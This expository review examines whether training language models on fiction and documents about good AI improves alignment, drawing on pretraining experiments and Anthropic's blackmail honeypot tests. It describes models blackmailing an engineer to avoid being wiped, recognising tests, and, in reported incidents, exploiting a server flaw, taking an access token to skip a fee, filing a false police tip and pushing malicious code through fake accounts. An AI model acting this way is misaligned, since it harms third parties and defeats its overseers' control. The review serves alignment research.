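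Their most practical reply is that developers can tell the model what the stories are. Anthropic's stories, which come later, are openly fictional. A heading could explain that people commissioned a story to show how they hope an AI will behave, so the model would have no deception to discover. Some of the critics support this too. Experiments with notices that called text false suggest that such a heading would barely weaken a story's effect, since models learned plausible claims even when the notice called them lies. It should weaken the effect even less for a story like Tern's, which does not claim that a ferry program exists. The developer should avoid asking the Assistant to pretend to be Tern, because an instruction to pretend did stop models from learning.

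This advice is reasonable, but it relies on evidence about how models learn facts. None of these experiments compared how models behaved after training on labelled and unlabelled stories.

### A cue that fades and a cue the model never learned

In the sleeper effect, a warning at first makes people discount a message, but they come to believe it as they forget the warning. A notice on a training document mostly fails to produce that initial discounting. A model may end up treating a text as true, even though it can identify the text as false, without ever having discounted it.

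The instruction to pretend did work. The researchers removed it before testing, and the model still answered truthfully. The instruction seems to have changed what the model learned, so there was no separate belief to emerge once it was removed.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found similar evidence. When their model answered a question about an alias, probes of its internal activity could not identify which string had come with the definition. The model was therefore probably not retrieving the source and then assessing its reliability. A failed probe is weak evidence, and the probes did succeed when the alias came before the string. But if the model keeps no usable record of the source, there is no such record to fade faster than the message.

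The results in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) look more like a fading cue. The researchers trained assistants on synthetic reports, company messages and news articles about an AI with an unusual habit, then asked them whether various unrelated people and things were real. After this training, the chance Qwen3-14B gave of Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and for the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* it rose from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. Starting every training document with a special marker that the model did not have to predict reduced the average belief in well-known fictional things from 52% to 26%.

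Later training can weaken a model's sense of what is fictional. If that sense had been limiting a story's influence, weakening it might increase that influence and produce a genuine sleeper effect. Nutter and colleagues did not test this, and the weakening could just as well be general damage from training a finished assistant on raw documents. It was much smaller when they trained the base model and transferred the changes to the assistant.

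So far, the evidence from language models only resembles the sleeper effect. To test for a real one, researchers would first need a label that clearly suppresses a story's effect on behaviour. They would then train the model further on unrelated text, alongside a control model that had never been trained on the story, and see whether the story's influence rose.

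## Pretraining experiments with stories and articles about AI

In most experiments with planted facts and labels, researchers train a finished model further on new documents. To see whether text about AI shapes a model from the start, they have to pretrain several models that differ in little besides that text. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, at about $35,000 each. Documents about well-behaved AI changed the models' answers a great deal, and most of the change remained after post-training. But these documents closely resembled the test, and two collections of pure fiction were much less effective.

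### Four models and a test

The control model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. For a second model, the team used a keyword filter to remove pages about AI. The filter removed any page that mentioned HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The team replaced the removed pages, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, with repeats of other pages. The last two models trained on the control's text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI behaving well, and the other's showed it behaving badly.

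A language model wrote each document from a test scenario, the action the AI took and the action it rejected. Each document had to be a news article, lecture or other text about such a case, explain the choice in terms of the AI's preferences, and avoid repeating the two options word for word. The documents averaged about 740 tokens, roughly a page.

The test has 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The team based training documents on 2,671 of them and held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The held-back questions tested whether the models had learned more than the answers to specific questions. The team asked each question in eight versions, using four wordings and both orders of the options, because small models often favour one position. Midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice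 questions, so that every model had been trained on the format.

The team checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2. It chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The intended answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, though a few are debatable. In one question, a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing the assistant, and the "misaligned" choice is to keep them confidential, as the assistant was instructed to do.

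### What the documents did before post-training

The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The control's 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, which suggests a weak preference between the options more than a strong inclination to misbehave. Good examples produced a clear preference that carried over to the held-out questions, while bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over.

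The filtered model provides the best evidence about ordinary web text, because its training involved no documents written for the test. Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter also removed a great deal of neutral writing about machine learning, so we can't tell from this result whether stories about murderous computers were responsible. Filtering added little when the training data also included the good examples. The base model's misalignment rate was 4% with both and 9% with the examples alone, and post-training nearly closed that gap.

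Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire, which was less closely related to the training documents. Base models trained on good examples scored lower than the control on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but hardly differed from it on broad traits such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. The researchers think the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on personality.

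### Fiction against scenario documents

It is unclear how much of this training text was narrative. If the team's six kinds of document were equally common, about a third would be science fiction passages or film summaries, and some of those barely tell a story. In a sample film summary, an AI called Lumen must decide how to design its successors, but the text soon becomes a bulleted list of reasons for its decision. A sample science fiction passage does tell a story, but its AI hero is an odd model of good behaviour. It has escaped human control and considers moving against its makers, but decides to reflect on its purpose first.

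In a separate test, described in an appendix, the team used only fiction, from Silverbook's two Hyperstition collections. One has 5,219 rewritten novels with a good AI companion (about 881 million tokens), and the other has 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a placeholder name (about 346 million tokens). The team added each collection to the midtraining of a model whose other training text they had filtered, and compared the results with those for scenario documents added at the same stage.

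The scenario documents did far better, and a filtered model trained on them chose the bad option only 2% of the time. The team describes the results for fiction as negative. The stories about the virtuous being had one modest success, when the prompt told the model that it was this being. The model then chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered control did, but filtering alone lowers the rate from 45% to 31%, so the stories may not have contributed.

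Tice and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. They say the main reason may be that the scenario documents dealt with the same high-stakes choices as the test. The stories mostly took place in ordinary, low-stakes settings, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to apply their lessons to a question about copying itself to another server. Most of the text in the stories is also about plot, scenery and other characters, and the good AI is often not the main character.

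This last difference is large. By the team's rough estimate, the stories about the virtuous being contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how it should behave. The scenario documents used in midtraining would number about 680,000 at 740 tokens each, and nearly all are built around one decision by an AI. If each of the 28,872 stories illustrates three principles, they contain fewer than 90,000 examples. The rewritten novels had more text than the scenario documents but very few plots, because each novel was about 170,000 tokens long.

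A shortage of examples probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The base models generally reached their final misalignment rates fairly early in midtraining, so the team thinks much less synthetic text might have been enough. If so, tens of thousands of illustrations should have had a visible effect, unless the model learned much less about the test from each one than from a scenario document.

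Outside researchers have argued that much of the main result may come from the similarity between the training documents and the test questions, if general stories about good AI do little and documents built from those questions do a lot. The held-out questions partly address this objection, since a model could not have passed them by remembering documents about their scenarios. But one model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger, so a model that had learned to pick the option of reporting the problem to humans would do well on both.

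The experiment is strong evidence against long, loosely related fiction as a remedy, at least for small models, but weak evidence against fiction in general, because the stories also differed from the scenario documents in length, setting, subject and the identity of the character. The team suggests writing stories about the virtuous being from the same scenarios that produced the successful documents. Testing very short stories would also help. Tern's story is almost entirely about one decision, and training on thousands like it would show whether narrative fails even when it is as dense as an article.

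### How much survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of replies. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better reply in each pair. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a method many developers now use.

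Before post-training, with prompts that began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", the misalignment rate was 44.7% for the control and 9.2% for the model with good examples throughout. After post-training, with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41.0% and 12.4%. The gap shrank from 35.5 to 28.6 percentage points, so about 81% of the effect remained. On the held-out questions, about 87% remained.

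The next table repeats the calculation for models trained on their documents at different stages. "Midtraining only" means about 500 million tokens of documents spread through midtraining. "At the end" means the same amount in a final billion tokens of training, the other half of which was repeated midtraining text. A minus sign means the model misbehaved less than the control.

| Documents added | Gap before post-training (points) | Gap after (points) | Share retained |
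|---|---|---|---|
| Good, throughout | −35.5 | −28.6 | 81% |
| Good, midtraining only | −38.7 | −20.8 | 54% |
| Good, at the end | −43.8 | −26.6 | 61% |
| Bad, throughout | +6.1 | −14.2 | Reversed |
| Bad, midtraining only | +22.5 | +5.8 | 26% |
| Bad, at the end | +28.8 | +6.5 | 23% |

Post-training narrowed the range of the models' rates from 1–74% to 12–48%. The models with good examples got worse, especially the one that received them only in midtraining, which went from 6% to 20%. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which dealt mainly with users who ask for something dangerous or abusive, and the test, which is about an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power.

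An effect is also more likely to last when later training doesn't oppose it. Post-training pushes a model towards good conduct in general, even if not on these exact questions, so we should expect it to remove more of a bad influence than of a good one. The contrast between 81% and 23% therefore doesn't prove that good examples influence a model more deeply.

(OpenAI later tested the same data with post-training for reasoning, and according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) such effects tend to disappear, as a later section explains.)

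### Why the prompt changes the answer

The share retained also depends on how the prompt describes the model. "Instructions only" means the prompt explained only how to answer.

| Prompt after post-training | Control | Good examples throughout | Share retained | Bad examples at the end | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 34.9% | 13.2% | 61% | 45.7% | 38% |
| "AI assistant" | 41.0% | 12.4% | 81% | 47.5% | 23% |
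| "Helpful AI assistant" | 40.3% | 14.1% | 74% | 47.1% | 24% |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" | 33.5% | 9.3% | 68% | 42.6% | 32% |

The gaps before post-training are the same in every row because the team gave the base models only one description. Most of the change between rows comes from the control. When its rate rises, the gap between it and the model with good examples widens, while the gap between it and the model with bad examples narrows, so the two shares move in opposite directions. Asking for honesty and harmlessness improves the control more than the model with good examples, which has less room to improve. The fairest figure for the good examples is probably 81%, but only because "AI assistant" is the closest match to the earlier prompts. Even so, any single figure is rough.

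 Even so, any single figure is a rough one.

Telling the control model that it was an AI assistant raised its misalignment rate from 34.9% to 41.0%, and from 29.2% to 38.8% on the held-out questions. The same prompt changed the filtered model's rate by about one percentage point or less, and the rate for the model with good examples hardly changed either. We would expect this pattern if ordinary web text had linked the idea of an AI with bad behaviour, and it supports that hypothesis more specifically than the overall rates do.

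### Bad examples that seemed to help

The strangest result came from the model trained with bad examples throughout, about seven million documents in which an AI does wrong. After post-training, it chose the bad option less often than the control did, 27% of the time compared with 41%.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with abusive language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum with few restrictions on what people post. On one set of prompts, a model with 10% toxic text scored 50 out of 100 for toxicity, against 41 for a model with none. After DPO, the model with toxic text scored 27 and the one without scored 39. Supervised fine-tuning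 produced a difference of under two points.

Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so concepts have to share. If each concept corresponds to a direction v, a vector of length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled with other concepts as the researchers added more data about it. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the models trained on 4chan. If a concept's internal representation overlaps little with others, later training can suppress the concept without damaging much else.

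This may not carry over to the conduct of AI systems. Post-training can suppress only what it targets, and the team's safety data included little about deceiving developers or seeking power. Models given bad examples late in training also ended up worse than the control, although they received only about a tenth as many. Part of the improvement came before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model given bad examples throughout fell substantially early in midtraining, even though the proportion of bad documents stayed the same. The team found no obvious mistake in the setup that would explain the drop.

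### Early, late or throughout

Before post-training, documents had more effect the later they appeared in training. The rate fell to 9% with good examples throughout, 6% with good examples in midtraining, and 1% with good examples at the end. After post-training, under the "AI assistant" prompt, the rates were 12%, 20% and 14% respectively. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by further training an existing base model on such documents, using about a tenth of the synthetic text.

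The comparison cannot isolate timing, because the amount and concentration of the documents also changed. They made up about 1% of the text in midtraining but half of it in the final stage. The model with good examples throughout retained a higher share, which seems to support elasticity (the pull back towards pretraining), but it also saw more than ten times as many documents, some of them late in training.

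*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point more systematically, though without stories about AI. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60% or never. Before it was introduced, the models saw only safe text.

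With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the least likely to comply with harmful requests. The model that saw only safe text was the most likely to comply, which fits the finding that adding good examples works better than filtering. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, introducing the material around 20% of the way through pretraining gave the best results.

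Starting early worked best with a different method of generating text. In some versions, the researchers scattered a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining. The model could then draft several continuations at once and drop those in which it predicted the tag would come next. This method depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and Sam and colleagues suggest that longer exposure strengthens it.

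Here too, models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it. The researchers reply that more material did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter as well. That argument is fair, but the experiment gives little guidance about adding stories at the very end of training, since even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training.

### Further training, harmless and harmful

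Companies often train a finished model further on ordinary tasks. Tice and colleagues imitated this with 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models stayed roughly where post-training had left them, whereas strong elasticity should have moved them back towards their rates before post-training. The model with bad examples throughout provides the strongest evidence, because post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%, leaving a large drop that could have been reversed.

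The team had found the opposite in an earlier round of experiments. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the control and a model with bad examples returned to their base rates, while models with good examples improved. The later experiment used six times as much text, so too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of drift. The models and their post-training also changed between the two rounds, and nobody has shown which change made the difference.

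None of the four main models, however, consistently resisted harmful training better than the others. The team fine-tuned them on innocent questions paired with subtly dangerous answers about medicine, finance or extreme sports. As with the models trained on insecure code, this narrow training led to much wider misconduct in all four, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on risky financial advice, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

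The clearest failure of durability in the study is that good examples in pretraining lowered the rate at which a model misbehaved by default, but did not reliably protect it once later examples showed the Assistant itself giving bad advice. Jose and Stastny found a similar failure when they trained a finished model on documents about cheating. The study's result fits interference from recent, direct examples better than elasticity.

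### Costs and a single run

Adding good examples slightly reduced general ability. After post-training, the control averaged 49% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for those that received them later. The largest falls were 11 points, on easy science questions and physical common sense. The good behaviour in the examples may not have caused the fall in physical common sense, because the model with bad examples throughout did just as badly on it. The order of the training text had changed in both models, which could have affected their scores.

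Tice and colleagues pretrained each model only once, so they could not check how much their results depended on chance. Random choices at the start of training can change the result, and the published margins of error cover only the differences between the eight versions of each question. The team cites research suggesting that training is fairly stable from run to run. A gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between retaining 54% and 61% could easily be, and perhaps the unexpected benefit of bad examples could be too.

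The benefit for a better-trained model is also uncertain. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, was not trained on these documents, yet it chose the bad option 13.6% of the time under the "AI assistant" prompt, almost as low as the 12.4% for the model with good examples throughout training. OLMo 3 had gone through a fuller version of the same post-training and was much more capable, so the documents may partly have made up for weaknesses that other training also removes.

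Repeating such experiments is expensive. Manifund's *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a 2026 grant proposal, plans two pretraining runs for each design and four repeats of the later stages, with models of up to three billion parameters. The computing budget is $742,500.

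## Anthropic's training stories and the models it has released

Tice and colleagues had to pretrain small models from scratch, whereas Anthropic could take the base models behind its commercial products and train them on stories after pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues report that such stories made models less likely to choose blackmail in a staged test. But training on conversations without fiction seems to have worked better with far less text. The released Claude models that trained on stories also received several other kinds of new safety training.

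### The blackmail test

In the test, a model handles email for an organisation and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Senior executives have approved the wipe. The model's only tool is email, and it fails the test if it uses the affair as leverage. Everyone in the scenario is fictional.

When models fail, they often reason from their goal. In one example, the model admits that blackmail is "an ethical gray area", then argues that being wiped would permanently end its service to American interests. Two companion tests similarly tempt the model, one to sabotage cancer research and the other to frame someone for crimes.

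Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the failures of the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by mistake, its training on practical tasks might have taught a bad habit that spread to other situations, or its safety training might have failed to cover some situations. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the assistant used no tools, so it taught the models little about how to act when they had access to an inbox and learned that they would be deleted. The researchers suggest that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AI characters behave.

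They rule out the other two explanations partly because misbehaviour on these tests fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model with no special preparation. If the rewards had been reinforcing blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen. However, that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether rewards for coding and other practical work had trained Claude 4 to pursue a goal by any available means.

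### The same AI under another name

Changing the AI's name tested the diagnosis more directly. In the cancer research scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

This fits the persona selection model. Safety training seems to have improved the character called Claude more than it improved AI characters in general, and a different name moved the model away from the improved character. But the test doesn't show where the worse behaviour came from. The model could have learned it from science fiction, essays about the dangers of AI, thrillers about cornered people, or practical training unrelated to any name.

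Anthropic's public explanation was more definite than this evidence justifies. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The best independent support is Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment, which also could not separate fiction from other writing about AI.

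### Fourteen million tokens of fiction

If bad expectations about AI characters caused the problem, stories with better characters might help. To generate such stories, the researchers gave a base model the text of Claude's constitution, followed by a note saying that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI. The note ended with the title of one of these stories, and the base model then wrote the story. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers did not ask for plots about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

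They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and fine-tuned it on a small, general set of conversations so that it could act as an assistant. They trained a control model on the conversations alone. The story-trained model had a significantly lower misalignment rate on the honeypot tests.

This is the most useful of Anthropic's experiments for judging the effect of stories, because the added text was all fiction. It also tested a kind of transfer that the scenario documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did not, since those documents described choices much like the ones in the test questions. Here the model was trained on stories about other subjects and then had to decide what to do with Kyle's secret.

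The weakness is that the control model was not trained on any other text in place of the stories. Training on fourteen million tokens of any fiction might have changed how the model continued a dramatic scenario. A second control could have been trained on stories of the same length about ferry captains or detectives, with no AI in them, and a third on stories about an AI that behaves badly. Those comparisons could have shown whether the AI's good conduct mattered or whether additional fiction was enough.

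Kutasov and colleagues also wanted the stories to change what a model expects of AI characters when it is not playing Claude. If the stories do this, they should help most when the AI in the test is not called Claude. Repeating the name test on a model trained on the stories would be an easy way to check this prediction, and would be better evidence for the diagnosis than a lower misalignment rate alone.

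### Stories that narrate reasons

A second collection contained about 12,000 stories of roughly 2,500 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. The researchers wrote them to show what they called good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what they think and feel. Many of the plots are ordinary, such as a hard conversation with a user.

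Tern's story describes only actions. A version in this style might add that Tern noticed a wish to keep the ferry timetable, decided this was no reason to use the password, and found the notes easier to write after that. Such thoughts are easier to include in fiction than in training conversations, because a conversation has to alternate between user and assistant, and the researchers preferred not to write the model's private reasoning for it.

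The researchers compared training on a mix of these stories and their documents about the constitution with training on the documents alone. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a misbehaviour rate of 30% would fall to 23% at the low end of that range and to 10% at the high end.

Part of the gain may have come from the extra text. The same researchers found that blackmail kept falling as they added constitutional documents, up to a total of 350 million tokens. Another 30 million tokens of such documents might also have helped, perhaps enough to explain a factor of 1.3. A factor of 3 is harder to explain that way, unless the original collection was small.

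Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered. They believe the psychological content was important, but they accept any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. To find out, they could remove the inner thoughts from the 12,000 stories and train another model on what was left. Until someone does that, the case for narrating reasons depends mostly on experiments with conversations.

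The collection is also less than a tenth the size of either set of fiction that had little effect on Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's larger models may be better at applying a story's lesson to a different situation, and its stories are much shorter. The two groups' experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

### Constitution documents and stories together

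In the most frequently quoted result, training on a large mixture of constitutional documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say that the mixture emphasised positive fiction, but they don't say what proportion of it was fiction. Training on a related collection of more than 300 million tokens, which they describe as including "some fictional stories", lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%. Neither result isolates the effect of stories, because both datasets also contained other material.

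Most of the text was expository. Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand narrower kinds. It then wrote documents of each kind, revised them and scored them for agreement with the constitution. The researchers filtered the collection by score. The instructions allowed some documents to be neutral or critical about the constitution, because uniform praise would not resemble the internet. They also banned overused names such as Sarah and Chen.

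Blog posts in this collection could quote the constitution, but stories, such as science fiction, were not supposed to mention it. The model therefore had to connect the characters' conduct with the principles described in other documents. Training on both kinds of text may help it do so, which would make the combination more useful than either kind alone.

Documents seem to teach models facts about the constitution better than conversations do. The researchers turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked a question and the assistant replied with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. A possible reason is that models learn most of their facts from documents, while conversations mainly teach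 them how to use those facts. The comparison doesn't show that fiction is better than an article.

### Advice that did more with less

Anthropic had first tried the more obvious method of training on examples of the right behaviour. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the honeypots and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The model's average misalignment rate across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

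The researchers got better replies by instructing the model that wrote them to value openness and respect for rules. They removed the instructions before training, so the new model saw only the replies, which now discussed the ethics of the choice as well as avoiding the bad option. Training on these replies lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both the old and new replies, so this is good evidence that discussing the ethics made a difference.

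The researchers then tried conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The approval rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay it causes. The assistant declines to choose a threshold by itself. It asks what went wrong in the incident and suggests allowing fast automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

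Three million tokens of such conversations lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Achieving a similar rate with the honeypot scenarios took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, so its improvement apparently extended beyond the three tests.

The table shows the main results. The first four rows and the last two start from different models and use different measures.

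| Added training text | Kind of text | Tokens | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting temptation | Scenarios with a choice | About 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | Scenarios with a choice | About 30 million | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | Scenarios with a choice | About 85 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users | Conversations | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
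| Constitutional collection | Mostly expository, some fiction | Over 300 million | Over 60% | 25% |
| Mixture emphasising stories | Expository and fiction, shares not given | Not given | 65% | 19% |

Sonnet 4 was a finished assistant, and its 22% is an average over three tests. The models in the last two rows had received only a general set of conversations after the documents, and their rates are for blackmail alone. The 22-fold reduction from advice and the threefold reduction from stories therefore can't be compared directly. Still, the advice conversations reached a much lower rate with about a hundredth as much text as the constitutional collection, and no result for stories comes close to that efficiency.

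One reason may be that the Assistant is the speaker, so the model does not have to connect a character such as Tern with the Assistant. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. In the last step of production, Claude rewrote each reply to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below its starting rate.

### Through reinforcement learning

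In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues say that training a model on documents about the constitution or stories about admirable AIs improved its conduct, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. The experiment behind this claim began with four versions of a small, Haiku-class model.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Conversations before reinforcement learning |
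|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General chats and tasks, with a little safety data |
| Documents only | Yes | The same general data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

All four then went through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on the automated assessment. The researchers describe the documents and the reinforcement learning as reinforcing each other.

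None of the four versions was trained on stories alone. The constitutional documents may have included some fiction, but the comparison between the baseline and the second version measures the effect of the whole collection. The last two versions also add other conversations. The claim that the effect of stories persists is therefore an extrapolation from documents that mostly weren't stories.

The choice of tasks also limits the claim. The researchers used only tasks that target harmlessness, because these seemed most likely to reduce misbehaviour. That was a sensible way to test whether reinforcement learning would make the documents redundant. It did not, since the baseline still misbehaved more often. But these tasks can't show whether the documents' effect would survive rewards for something other than good conduct.

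Much of the reinforcement learning for commercial models uses coding and other tasks where success is easy to check. Kutasov and colleagues note that this part of training is growing quickly, and they don't expect their methods to prevent cheating if the training tasks encourage it. OpenAI's experiments with post-training for reasoning, covered in the next section, suggest that the effects of such methods are less durable.

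Changes to the reinforcement learning also reduced misbehaviour without the use of documents. Separately, the researchers took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the assistant never needed. Models trained on a mixture that included these chats improved faster on the honeypots. The gain was small but significant, and it supports the idea that Claude 4's safety training had been too narrow. It also suggests another possible cause of later models' good results.

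### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

After training on the constitutional documents, the model's answers about Claude differed from its answers about itself. The researchers then added conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful answers in line with the constitution, but the gap remained.

Similarly, in the name test, Sonnet 4 behaved better as Claude than under another name. Together, the two results suggest that safety training improves a character the model does not always play. General stories about good AI could then be more useful, because they might improve the other characters the model plays. But they could also be less useful, since a model that does not fully identify with Claude is unlikely to identify closely with an invented ferry program.

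Reinforcement learning raised scores for recall of the constitution but not for answers to open-ended questions, and Kutasov and colleagues could not explain why.

### Zero blackmail since Haiku 4.5

The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's claim that its models have stopped blackmailing people in tests since Claude Haiku 4.5 and get perfect scores on this set of evaluations. The same article describes the new training materials, including stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress, so a reader could easily conclude that the stories produced the scores.

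That conclusion is almost certainly wrong for Haiku 4.5, which came out before Anthropic introduced the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, used in every model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the honeypots, and such training can lower the misalignment rate on its own. A good score also may not carry over to other situations. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios.

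When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to report full results for the three scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised tests without mentioning them. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently when the emails are real.

The zero for Opus 4.5 is more informative because that model had not been trained on honeypots. But its training combined stories with constitutional documents, high-quality conversations, more varied reinforcement learning and what Kutasov and colleagues call more prosaic improvements. They have not published a version of Opus 4.5 trained without the stories, so nobody outside the company can say how much the stories contributed to its score.

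Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the test, because the press covered the story of Kyle and his affair extensively. The researchers used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, which ensured that it was not in their pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues say that 0% describes performance on their current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations.

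### Failures outside the blackmail test

After blackmail became rare, Anthropic researchers looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces. They found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail, and a blackmail test would not have revealed them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described real incidents in which Claude had acted on live websites in ways nobody intended. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a police tip form for an unsolved murder and submitted a claim to have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

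According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. The motive was easier to see in other cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server's software and used that flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

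Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The models' actions were directed at finishing a task. Nobody was threatening to switch them off, and they had no rival to defeat. A perfect score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks this tendency, and rewarding models for completing tasks might well strengthen it.

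The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than some earlier ones. In a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In the worst known episode, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 does such things in ordinary use.

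Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the newer models realising they were being evaluated. The same uncertainty applies to the blackmail scores, and in both cases a lower misalignment rate cannot show which explanation is right.

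Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and other security incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 came after Opus 4.5, so it had probably been trained on stories about admirable AIs. Its training as a whole evidently had not given it a disposition that held in every situation. This does not prove the stories failed. Without them, Mythos 5 might have misbehaved in twenty of the 43 runs instead of nine, or still in nine, and released models have no matched control that would show which.

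### What a clean record can prove

Long use without serious trouble might provide some of the evidence that tests lack. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. However, METR found several of the supporting arguments weak.

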